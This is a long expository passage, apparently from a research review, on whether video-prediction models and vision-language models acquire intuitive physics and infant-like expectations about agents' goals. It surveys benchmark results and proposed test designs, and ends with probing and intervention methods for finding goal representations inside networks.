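A model that predicts pixels is penalised for every leaf it draws in the wrong place. No one specifies in advance what V-JEPA's features should describe, so its encoder can leave out the leaves and keep what is predictable, such as where the tree is. This freedom might also let it drop details that matter for recognising a goal, such as which of two similar toys a hand is approaching.

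V-JEPA is trained to fill gaps in videos, which is not strictly predicting what comes next. At test, however, it receives the first frames and predicts the features of the following ones. Its surprise score is the distance between the predicted features and those of the actual frames.

If an ideal predictor were trained with absolute error, such a score would show which outcome it expected, but not how strongly. Suppose a hand will go to toy A with probability *p* and to toy B otherwise. Predicting only the likelier outcome minimizes expected absolute error whether *p* is 0.51 or 0.99, so the two possible errors differ by the same amount in both cases. With squared error, the difference grows as *p* rises above 0.5.

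### Surprise at impossible events

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA models on three sets of paired videos, with one possible and one impossible video in each pair. The largest model's surprise score was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. It had not trained on any of these sets. Networks with random weights were near chance on most kinds of violation, but they reached 58% on GRASP's videos of unsupported objects, so some pairs must differ in ways unrelated to physics.

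Scores varied a lot between physical principles. A smaller V-JEPA, trained only on online tutorials, scored about 86% on object permanence in IntPhys and 98% on support in GRASP, but did no better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model's low frame rate makes interactions between objects hard to track.

For comparison, the researchers tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two models that answer in text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 does not isolate the effect of predicting features, because VideoMAEv2 also differs from the feature-predicting model in its training videos and in what it had to predict. The text models had a different test, in which they were given both videos and had to name the impossible one. For every model, the researchers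 chose how much of the video it was given before predicting, and reported the setting that worked best.

V-JEPA's success did not require much variety in its footage. A version trained on only 128 hours of tutorials scored over 70% on every IntPhys property, although it made about 2,000 passes over them, the equivalent of 30 years of video. The kind of footage mattered more than the amount. A version trained only on short clips of simple manipulations, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance.

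Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. For object permanence and a few other principles, this is a reasonable claim about what a learner can acquire, because nothing in V-JEPA's design specifies objects. The tests do not show how infants acquire the same expectations, and they do not include agents, which Spelke lists as a separate core concept.

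### Flipped videos and harder scenes

An object that vanishes also breaks the usual patterns of motion in natural video, where patches of colour seldom jump or disappear. V-JEPA could therefore make a large prediction error even if it had learned nothing about physics. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate these two explanations by mirroring videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, turning them upside down or playing them backwards. All three changes preserve the overall statistics of motion. A mirrored scene still obeys the laws of physics, but a scene with falling or colliding objects generally does not when it is turned upside down or played backwards.

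On GRASP, V-JEPA behaved as it should, showing surprise at the upside-down and reversed videos but not at the mirrored ones. It did the opposite on IntPhys, where it had scored 98%, showing surprise at the mirrored videos but not at the impossible ones. Knowledge of physics can't explain the IntPhys result. The abstract by Hu and colleagues does not report how large these effects are. Even the GRASP result has a simpler explanation, since a model that had only learned that things in videos tend to move downwards would also show surprise when they rise.

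Some of the people who had tested V-JEPA then built a harder test set, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses realistic scenes with complex lighting, cluttered backgrounds and cameras that sometimes move. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either carries straight on or changes course. Carrying straight on is right only when the path is clear, and changing course only when there is a brick, so a model gains nothing from finding one of the outcomes easier to predict.

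The table shows accuracy on both sets, as Bordes and colleagues report it.

| Observer | What it predicts | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned features | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned features | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | Images compressed by an autoencoder | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| Adults | | – | 96.4 |

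The drop is steep, and the models' figures are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. The drop doesn't show that V-JEPA's earlier score was an artefact, because IntPhys 2 also requires a longer memory. Objects stay hidden for longer, and V-JEPA works on clips of three or four seconds. Cosmos predicts images that have only been compressed, yet it scored 85% on the older IntPhys test, so learning features and predictions together may matter less than Garrido and colleagues supposed.

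### Where in the picture the surprise occurs

A surprise score usually averages prediction error over a whole video. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible and computed a second score from only the patches at that place and time. They applied this method to several versions of V-JEPA, including one they trained on video from children's head-mounted cameras.

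At an early stage of that model's training, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 24 of these, only the local score correctly identified the impossible video, because errors elsewhere in the picture swamped the difference in the whole-video score. In the other 19, only the whole-video score was correct, and a standard test would have counted these as successes even though the model's error at the violation was larger for the possible video.

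The difference can be large for a single principle. A V-JEPA trained on other head-camera footage got about 80% on one set of continuity videos with the usual score but 54% with the local one. The original V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%. Xu and Cai also found pairs in which the *possible* video produced the larger error at the crucial spot. They suspect this is because an object was moving there, while in the impossible video it had vanished, leaving a still background that was easy to predict.

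A needless detour involves more movement than a direct path, and movement is harder to predict than a still background. A model could therefore appear to expect agents to act efficiently just because it makes larger prediction errors on detours.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's prediction changes when, and only when, it should. Eleven video generators continued pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite futures, such as one of a box that sticks out from a table just too far to stay up and one of a box that doesn't. A model passes a pair only if both continuations are right, so guessing gives 25% and always predicting the same outcome gives 0%.

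The best model passed 18.3%. The comparison with guessing is slightly unfair, because a video also failed if its outcome was unclear or the two automatic judges disagreed about it. A second test avoids this problem by using four pictures with equal steps between them, where only the middle step changes the outcome. Luo and colleagues compared how often each model changed its prediction:

selective sensitivity = changes at the middle step − changes at the outer steps

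Both terms are rates between 0 and 1. A vision-language model changed its answer at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, a difference of 0.46. For the video generators the difference was between −0.07 and 0.07, so a decisive change altered their output about as often as an irrelevant one. Telling the best generator the outcome in words raised its score on the pairs to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the right outcome even though it could not infer it from the picture.

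These models generate videos, and V-JEPA was not among them. The result still counts against the idea that a large enough video predictor will automatically represent whatever determines the future. A goal is harder to represent than an overhang because no single frame shows it.

### Footage from children's head-mounted cameras

Camera operators and editors choose what online videos show. Infants see something quite different, so perhaps V-JEPA has learned from the wrong kind of video. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

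The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video. A model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and a pixel predictor trained on SAYCam scored 53%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements.

That is possible, but the experiment can't distinguish good training footage from bad when every model is close to chance. The SAYCam model also had little training. Xu and Cai calculate from its stored settings that it had processed about 260 hours of clips, less than one full pass over its footage. The tutorial model had processed 30 years of clips.

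Xu and Cai trained their own model for longer, on BabyView, the 868-hour collection that Aw and colleagues had used. After this training, it scored in the mid-50s on IntPhys and around 50% on a second set of physics videos. It had still processed only about a hundredth as many clips as the original V-JEPA.

Aw and colleagues' network scored near-perfectly at predicting how a hand moves objects, but this task was less demanding than the physics tests, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Their test used only two frames, less than half a second apart, and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. A network can pass by moving the right object roughly the right way. The physics tests require a model to remember a hidden object for seconds and to have a larger error when the object fails to reappear. Aw and colleagues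 note that their test does not cover object permanence.

Their other measurements also concern what is in front of the camera. The network could track points from one frame to the next about as well as systems trained with labels, and it identified the farther of two points with over 90% accuracy. To find an object's outline without having trained the network on labeled objects, the researchers shifted one patch of the object in the input and saw which other patches moved with it in the prediction.

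Much of the network's success depended on how the researchers posed the prediction problem. It did substantially worse on these tasks when they hid patches evenly across both frames instead of showing the first frame whole. V-JEPA 2 did very well on the hand test after training on online video, but not after training on BabyView. So a few months of a child's visual experience may contain what a learner needs to find objects, and perhaps agents, even though not every predictor can extract it.

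### Continuing a scene from a person's state of mind

Research on natural footage provides much less evidence about agents. *MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether video models connect mental states with behaviour. It gives eleven video generators a picture and a text describing what a person in the picture perceives, believes or wants. The text never mentions an action, so the model has to supply one. For example, if a man believes that something is in a box, the video should show him opening that box even if it is empty.

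Each of the 372 pictures has two texts, which differ in the person's state of mind and call for different behaviour. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each video showed the intended action. On a sample of 100 videos, its judgements matched the majority view of ten human experts 92% of the time.

Google's Veo 3.1 was the most accurate, showing the intended action in 59.5% of its videos. Kling reached 47.2%, Wan 2.6 reached 39.0%, and LTX 2.3 was lowest at 11.9%. A model that ignored the text and always showed one of the two actions would score about 50%, so only Veo did better than that. Many of the weaker models' videos must have shown neither action. LTX 2.3 scored lowest even though it had one of the highest ratings for everyday plausibility, at 4.5 out of 5.

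The models often have a person act on where things really are instead of on what the person believes, an error Li, Liu and colleagues call "Omniscient Bias". The frame transformer made the same kind of error in the grid world. In both cases, the error is not evidence against infant-like expectations, because infants under one year old are not known to do better.

The texts about desires are more relevant, and Veo scored 61.6% on them. But they give the model a goal and require it to produce behaviour that fits, whereas infants in Woodward's tests see the behaviour and have to infer the goal. A model could do well at the first task and poorly at the second, especially if it learned from captions what people who want something usually do.

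The paired results also need some caution. Li, Liu and colleagues report that Wan 2.6 showed the intended action for both texts in 51.1% of pairs, but for only 39.0% of all texts. These figures can't both describe the same set of scenes, so the pair analysis probably covers fewer scenes.

*SVBench* (2025) also tests video generators on social reasoning, using scenes adapted from psychology experiments. In one gaze-following example, the generated video looked plausible but omitted the gaze cue and didn't show the experiment taking place. A video generator can evidently produce natural-looking people who don't respond to each other as the scene requires.

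### Matching human judgements of social scenes

A second line of research compares what models compute from a video with what people see in it. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), Garcia, McMahon and colleagues used 250 silent three-second clips of people doing everyday things. At least ten raters had scored each clip for features such as how close the people in it are to each other, whether they face each other, whether they act jointly and whether the action is directed at an object.

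The researchers fed the clips to 348 image models and 8 video models. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings of 200 clips from the model's internal activity, then tested it on the other 50. They did the same with language models, which received people's written descriptions of the clips.

Many vision models predicted ratings of a scene's size as well as the agreement between raters allows, but they were much worse at predicting ratings of social features. The best model for every rating of actions, interaction or emotion was a language model, although far fewer language models were tested. On average, language models were clearly better than vision models at predicting ratings of joint action and emotional intensity, but not significantly better at predicting whether an action was directed at an object. The language models had a considerable advantage because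 they were given a description by a person who had already watched the clip and picked out what was important.

Most of the video models in this comparison had learned to label actions, so it provides little evidence about prediction. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, included recent versions of V-JEPA, which learns by prediction. They showed 245 people three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From 49,484 choices, they worked out how similar people found each pair of clips.

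Two V-JEPA models accounted for 0.058 and 0.086 of the variance in these similarities. People do not fully agree with each other, so the most any model could account for was about 0.213. The best language model reached 0.134 from captions, and a small video model trained on action labels reached 0.124. Predicting video was therefore not enough by itself to make a model organise the clips as people do, and training on action labels brought a model closer.

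Garcia and Isik then adjusted fewer than 2% of V-JEPA's weights to fit people's choices, and the match rose to about 0.17. The adjustment also helped with the *PHASE* animations of two struggling shapes, which the model had not seen. A simple classifier using the model's features identified the kind of interaction in 81% of new animations, compared with 55% before the adjustment. Garcia and Isik take this as a sign that the video model already contained social information that was hard to extract. That seems plausible given how small a share of the weights they changed, but they used people's choices to bring that information out.

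None of this measures goal expectations, and a model could match such ratings without representing a goal. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) reduced each of the same clips to twelve numbers giving each person's 3D position and facing direction. Those numbers predicted people's ratings almost as well as a full description of both bodies. The full description predicted every social rating better than at least 74% of the vision models did, and it outperformed 99% of them on whether the two people were facing each other.

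So human judgements of these clips depend heavily on simple geometry, and most vision models do not make that geometry easy to read out. Adding the twelve numbers made nearly all of the models better at judging who faces whom. Facing direction helps predict what someone is about to do, so the models' weakness here may be a reason to expect trouble with goals, but Qin and Isik accept that judging motives and intentions probably requires more than position and direction.

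### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have tested a model trained only on natural footage for the goal expectation or the efficiency expectation. In the closest tests, the researchers supplied the hand's new position or the person's state of mind.

Video models may learn to expect efficient movement before they learn to expect goals. A few seconds of someone walking around a table are enough to show that people avoid unnecessary detours. Footage showing that people pursue objects rather than places has to include a person choosing an object, the object moving to a new place, and the person choosing again. That sequence will rarely fit into the three or four seconds that V-JEPA processes at once.

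A memory this short also limits how the model can be tested. Eight familiarisation trials would be too long, but a quick reach, a swap and the start of a second reach might just fit. One reach may be enough, since the frame transformer managed the goal-directed task with one familiarisation trial. A model might fail on coloured shapes only because it had never seen anything like them, so the videos should show real hands and toys, as Woodward's experiment did.

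Such a test would then need to cancel out everything that makes one ending harder to predict than the other. The groups of four in IntPhys 2 suggest how. Half the videos begin with the hand choosing toy A and half with it choosing toy B, and both kinds continue with the same two endings. Suppose that the model's error is 0.50 when the hand goes to A and 0.60 when it goes to B, because B has a complicated pattern, and that an unexpected choice adds 0.05:

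| First choice | Error if the hand then goes to A | Error if the hand then goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Toy A | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Toy B | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The model has a goal expectation, but its pairwise accuracy is only 50%, because B produces the larger error in both rows. Averaging the two differences between the unexpected and the expected ending removes the effect of the pattern:

expectation = ½ × [(0.65 − 0.50) + (0.55 − 0.60)] = 0.05

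A negative result would mean the model predicted that the hand would return to its old place. Since V-JEPA reacted to mirrored videos, each video should also be shown mirrored, so that a bias towards one side cannot affect the average.

The model could still be following the rule "whatever the hand touched before, it will touch again". One control is to replace the hand with a stick, as Woodward did with her inanimate object, and see whether the effect shrinks. Another is to play the first reach backwards, so that the hand starts on the toy and withdraws. The frames are the same, but the hand no longer approaches anything. If the model's expectation is just as strong after the reversed reach, it comes from having seen the hand and the toy together.

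Simple features of movement can partly predict how people judge social animations. In *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, Yun and Lu (2025) had participants judge the similarity of 27 animations of two triangles. A few measurements, such as average speed, distance and duration, correlated with these judgements at 0.34, not far below the 0.41 for the verbs people used to describe the animations. Any test of a model's expectations about agents should therefore also report how well such measurements alone do, and how well an untrained network does.

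Comparing a detour with a straight path has two weaknesses as a test of whether a model expects people to move efficiently. The detour contains more movement, and if a barrier blocks the straight path, the model's surprise may only reflect a person passing through a solid object. A cleaner test shows the *same* long route twice, once with a shortcut open and once with it blocked. The person's movement is identical and physically possible in both videos. If the model expects efficient movement, only the video with the open shortcut should be surprising, and Xu and Cai's local score would keep the extra obstacle from affecting the result.

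Models that generate video could take a version of the flip test. A person stands behind a wall, with the goal on the other side, and the experimenter lengthens the wall on the left a little at a time. If people follow the noisy-rational rule from inverse planning, the share who go left should be

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (length of right route − length of left route)))

With β = 1, the probability of going left is 0.88 when the left route is shorter by 2 units, 0.5 when the routes are equal and 0.12 when the left route is longer by 2. A model that predicts efficient movement should show most people going left when the left route is shorter and right when it is longer, with the change centred on the point where the routes are equal. As a control, the experimenter could add the same length of wall somewhere that affects neither route. A generator that only reacts to changes in the picture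 would change its predictions just as much in this control.

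## Large multimodal models questioned about goals and intentions

Large multimodal models, which include the vision-language models in earlier comparisons, can answer questions in words, so researchers can ask them about goals directly. For example, researchers can show a model a picture of someone reaching for a cup and ask what the person wants.

Most large multimodal models start from a language model. An encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and further training teaches the language model to use these numbers alongside words. The models are trained mostly to predict the next word, so they are generic predictors. But unlike V-JEPA, they learn from captions and other text written by people who already have a notion of agents. If a caption reads "a boy stretches to get the ball", its writer has already picked out the agent and the goal.

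An answer is also a different measure from a surprise score. A model can answer correctly because the wording of the question or the options reveals the answer, or incorrectly because it misread the picture.

### Photographs of people

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, built two sets of questions. The first, IntentBench, has 100 pictures, mostly of ambiguous social situations, with questions about what someone in the picture intends. All 37 models tested scored above chance (about 25%), and GPT-4o came close to the human baseline. Larger models tended to do better, although size accounted for only 28% of the variation in scores.

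The human baseline for IntentBench came from 22 college students. If fewer than 80% of them answered a question correctly, the researchers rewrote it and tested it on new people. The benchmark therefore contains only questions on which people largely agree, and these probably also have the most consistent answers in human writing.

A larger test set, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about twelve abilities. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, used it to test 230 models with eleven prompts. They presented each question several times with the options in a different order, so that a model could not gain by favouring the first option. The table shows some of the scores for two abilities.

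| Observer | Intentions (%) | Perspective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 87.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5 | 28.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.8 | 34.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 34.7 | 73.8 |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 30.7 | 83.3 |

Two models from 2024 already scored higher than people on questions about intentions. The scores in the last two rows look wrong. Seven of the 30 models with published scores reverse the usual pattern in this way, doing well on perspective and poorly on intentions. QVQ comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 50 points higher on intentions, so the gap seems more likely to come from how the researchers ran or scored these models than from a real difference in ability.

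Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lack core knowledge, because the models generally do worse on abilities that children acquire early than on later ones. This conclusion depends on the assumed order of acquisition, which follows Piaget's stages and places the understanding of intentions in the last stage, beginning at about eleven. Spelke's list of core knowledge includes infants' expectations about agents, so by that list the models' scores on intentions would count as evidence for core knowledge. But the questions don't test infant abilities, because working out what people in an ambiguous photograph are trying to do often takes cultural knowledge that no infant has.

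### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also name the right intention without understanding the picture. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, asked four models open-ended questions about 30 pictures. GPT-4 did best, but even good models often had trouble with scenes of bullying or cheating. The smaller models sometimes gave the right intention while relying on the wrong visual cues, presumably by guessing what people in such scenes usually want.

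Li, Gao and colleagues tested whether models were using shortcuts, with a method they call concept hacking. They took 45 of their questions and altered each picture so that the same question had the opposite answer. A model that relies on how such scenes usually turn out should get the original right and the altered version wrong. GPT-4o was among the models that scored well on the originals and below chance on the altered versions. Most models scored above chance on both, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both.

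Forty-five pairs are too few to show how much shortcuts contribute to the scores on each of the twelve abilities, so the scores on intentions could depend on shortcuts a lot or hardly at all. A larger set of pairs about intentions alone would settle this. For example, a pair might use the same room and the same question, but show a woman reaching past a glass for a book in one picture and past the book for the glass in the other.

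### What another person can see

The second set by Gao and colleagues, PerspectBench, adapts a test by Piaget in which a child has to work out how a model landscape looks to someone on the other side. In the new version, a doll faces a group of cans, and the model being tested has to work out what the doll sees. All 37 models scored clearly below the chance level of 29% on the 241 questions, which suggests that they chose their own view of the cans rather than guessing. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Gao and colleagues suggested that this type of model might be incapable of taking another viewpoint.

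Later results count against that. OpenAI's o1 scored 55% on CoreCognition's questions about perspective, and one newer model has solved a related task completely. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a version of the Director Task. A director stands across a table, and a partition hides one of three blocks from the director's view. If the director asks for the largest block to be moved, the right choice is the largest one the director can see.

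Gemini 3.0 Pro chose correctly in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none. Yet on average the nine models could list the blocks visible to the director in 71% of scenes. Several did much better when they had to list those blocks just before choosing. Gemini 3.5 Flash then got all 12 right, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 10 each, but GPT-5.4 still got none. The models answered without first reasoning in writing, and such reasoning would probably have helped them. People also make this mistake. In a 2004 experiment, adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and six-year-olds 52% of the time.

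These failures have little bearing on the goal expectation. In BIB and in Woodward's experiment, the agent can see both objects, so an observer doesn't need to track separately what the agent sees. The Director Task is closer to the experiment with transparent and opaque covers, in which the infants were already sixteen months old.

### Triangles described in words and shown in pictures

Photographs of people contain tools, clothes and rooms that hint at what the people are doing. TriangleCOPA, a test set from 2015, removes these hints. It consists of 100 short animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film, each with a written description, a question and two possible answers. In one, a circle pushes a small triangle, and then a big triangle chases the circle. The possible answers are that the big triangle is angry, or that it is friendly and wants to say hello.

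Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon (2024) tested two early vision-language models, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark*. They told the models to treat the shapes as people, then gave them either a written description of the animation or frames from it.

| Model | From the description (out of 100) | From the frames (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 100 | 64 |
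| LLaVA-1.5 | 87 | 53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (text only) | 98 | – |

Guessing would reach 64 less than once in a hundred attempts, so GPT-4V did get some information from the frames. But it got far more from the descriptions, and Mixtral, which cannot process images, did nearly as well with the descriptions alone.

The descriptions use verbs such as "pushes" and "chases", so whoever wrote them had already interpreted the movement of shapes as the actions of agents, which is the step an infant has to take. The models only had to give a likely reason why someone might chase a person who has just pushed a friend, and human stories contain many examples of this. With the frames, the models had to interpret the movement themselves, and they often could not even identify the shapes' relative positions. Chemburkar and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

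Both vision-language models are long out of date, but Zhang and colleagues gave their nine models from 2026 a similar test, the Frith–Happé animations, which are twelve silent clips of two triangles. In four clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In another four, one chases or follows the other, and in the rest they drift independently. The models described each clip in their own words, after a prompt that did not mention minds or goals. Three smaller language models then rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5.

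The average intention rating was 2.31 for clips of mocking and persuading, 1.97 for chasing and 0.92 for drifting. Adults' descriptions of the mocking and persuading clips had averaged 4.3 in an earlier study, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models attribute too little intention. This is true for those clips, but the models did much better with chasing. On a scale combining intention and accuracy ratings, they differed from adults by 2.13 points on mocking and persuading and by only 0.51 on chasing. The infants' expectations concern agents that approach things, which is much more like chasing than mocking.

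The models were also at a disadvantage because they saw sixteen frames arranged in a single picture instead of watching the triangles move. When the frames had no numbers, none of the nine models attributed both more intention to mocking than to chasing and more to chasing than to drifting. Five did when the frames were numbered, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. So part of the difficulty was working out the order of the frames.

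Zhang and colleagues also reversed the order of the frames for four of the models. The average ratings hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the models match patterns of movement without following what happens. They may be right, but a reversed clip can still look intentional, as when a chase becomes another chase with the roles exchanged. We would need people's descriptions of the reversed clips to know how much the ratings should have fallen.

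The swap videos by Treger and Ullman are closer to the infant experiments. The best models matched adults on the animate actors in these videos, but those actors were recognisable girls and dogs rather than plain shapes.

### Points of light and a missing ball

A point-light display reduces a moving person to a few dots at the joints. People readily see someone walking or dancing in the dots, and even newborns prefer such movement to other kinds. In *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) made a test set, ActPLD, from 228 of these displays. For each display, the models chose the action or the intention from three options.

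In the 158 displays of a single person, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right intention 46% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored 37%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31%. Guessing would usually give a score between 26% and 41%, so only Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o clearly did better, although Kadambi and colleagues report that every model was above chance. In the 70 displays of two people, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly better than chance, at 48%. The human baseline was about 93%, but it came from two people.

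The models received only eight consecutive frames, each 128 pixels wide, which cover about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second. That is hardly enough to tell sweeping from mopping. The displays also omit all objects, so they don't show the person's goal. ActPLD mostly tests whether a model can recognise a body and its action from dots, while the infants in BIB's tests formed expectations about shapes without bodies.

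A test presented in 2026 asks for something closer to inferring a goal. Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues, in *Spot The Ball*, removed the ball from photographs of football, basketball and volleyball matches and had people and models say where it had been. One can write the problem in the same form as inverse planning:

P(ball here | players' poses) ∝ P(players' poses | ball here) × P(ball here)

People used where the players were looking and how they stood to find the ball in 20% to 34% of cases, depending on the sport. Versions of Gemini, GPT, LLaMA and Qwen found it in 17% at most. They tended to guess the centre of the picture or a spot near a player, which amounts to ignoring what the players are doing.

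Weak vision could explain many of these failures. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% on the visual puzzles in *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which contain no agents, while adults scored 94.1%. The models tested were particularly bad at following a line where it crosses other lines. A model that loses track of a line may also lose track of a triangle, whatever it knows about goals. Poor scores on tests with moving shapes are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept of an agent.

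### Learned from behaviour or copied from people

If a future model answers all of these questions correctly, one could conclude that the concept of an agent is easy to learn, since companies with different data and architectures keep producing models that have it. One could also conclude that all of these models copied the concept from human writing, which they have in common, and so hardly count as independent learners.

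Copying is a concern because a model that predicts human text has to track the concepts people use, whether or not those concepts summarise anything real. For example, language models can explain what a typical Leo wants from life, but this is not evidence that star signs are a natural abstraction.

The point can be put in terms of odds. Let N be the hypothesis that a learner would form the concept of an agent from behaviour alone. Success multiplies the odds of N by

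P(success | N) / P(success | not N)

A model trained on human text would probably succeed whether or not N is true. If its probability of success is 0.95 when N is true and 0.90 when N is false, success raises the odds of N by a factor of only 1.06. For a model trained on video without text, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.1, and success would raise the odds fivefold. These numbers are invented, but the ratio for the text-trained model will be close to 1 for any concept that people write about often.

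The evidence so far fits copying better, at least for the older models. GPT-4V scored perfectly on written descriptions but poorly on frames, as one would expect of a model that learned about goals mainly from stories. Li, Gao and colleagues also found that describing the concept behind a question raised the models' accuracy by more than 6%, more than any of their other prompts did. The models had evidently learned something about these concepts that they did not apply to a picture until the prompt described the concept in words.

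A comparison with older children hints at the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 and 2026 the same tasks as 1,547 children aged five to twelve, including illustrated stories about what characters believe and feel. Larger models made errors like those of more able children, and smaller models made errors like those of less able children. But the children found questions about the story's facts, a character's emotions and false beliefs unequally hard, while the models did about equally well on all three. This would make sense if the models had learned about facts, feelings and beliefs from the same books, although the stories may also have been in their training data.

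A model that copies the concept still has to connect it with pictures that nobody has described, and the best models of 2026 can do this at least some of the time, so copying does not make the concept useless or shallow. People also talk so much about what others want because the concept helps them predict each other. But that is evidence about human learners, and obtaining it does not require a language model.

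Better tests could show how far a model's concept extends beyond familiar descriptions. Researchers could use BIB's plain shapes, leave out any mention of agents or goals, and offer two pictures as answers, as Treger and Ullman did. They could also measure surprise without asking a question. For example, they could write out the scene with the swapped objects as a list of coordinates, one line per step, and compare the probabilities a language model assigns to a step towards each object. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which is available for models with downloadable weights.

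A model that passed such a test would have learned more than phrases about wanting. But it could still have learned from novels that creatures pursue things, and then applied that idea to coordinates. Ruling this out requires changing the model's training, because no change to the test can do so.

The most direct way to test whether a goal expectation depends on language would be to train two copies of a network on the same videos, one with captions and one without, and give both the same surprise test. If both had an equally strong goal expectation, language would be unnecessary. If only the copy with captions had it, researchers could train a third copy with captions that leave out words for wanting, trying or choosing. If the third copy still had the expectation, it could not have come from those words.

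Recordings from children's head-mounted cameras would suit this experiment because they contain far less language than the web. Tan and colleagues wanted to include a vision-language model trained on such recordings but had no access to one that could generate answers. Parents also often talk to children about what people want, so researchers would need to compare such a model with one trained on the images alone.

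## Looking inside predictors for a representation of the agent

Training one copy of a network with captions and another without would show where a goal expectation comes from, but not what it consists of. When the frame transformer has a larger error for the wrong object, it may have stored something like "this agent wants the heart", or it may be using a shortcut such as "the agent will go to whatever it touched last". New behavioural tests can rule out one shortcut at a time, but an untested one will usually also fit the results. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output.

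A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. Each layer reads these lists and adds to them, and the last layer's lists determine the prediction. A goal representation would be some feature of these numbers that varies with what the agent wants and that the predictions depend on.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity. If **x** is the list of numbers at one layer and the agent wants either object A or object B, a linear probe estimates

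P(agent wants A) = σ(**w** · **x** + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. Researchers fit **w** and b on scenes where they know the goal, then measure the probe's accuracy on new scenes. The network's own weights stay fixed.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network computes a property. An untrained network also preserves much of the information in its input, so the probe may be computing the property itself. Researchers can check for this by probing untrained networks or by training probes on meaningless labels. Even if the trained network does compute the property, its predictions may not depend on it.

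To find out whether they do, researchers intervene on the activity and see how the output changes. They can patch it, replacing some of the numbers with those the network computed for a different input, or steer it by adding a multiple of a chosen direction:

**x**′ = **x** + α**v**

A convincing intervention changes only the predictions it is meant to change. If researchers switch the goal from A to B, the model should predict that the agent will head for B and that the walls will stay where they were. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for models that simulate many steps ahead, requiring a single edit to produce the whole intended course of events, not just a different next step.

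A probe can predict a model's commitment to an action even when interventions on the same activity do not reliably control that action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted how committed a language model was to its next action with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. None of the interventions on the same activity could reliably control the action. The researchers do not conclude that this activity has no effect, because they tried only certain layers and directions.

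### The beliefs of an ideal observer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. A process with a few hidden states produced the symbols. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every symbol:

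new belief = (old belief × T) / total

Here T contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other state while producing the observed symbol. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

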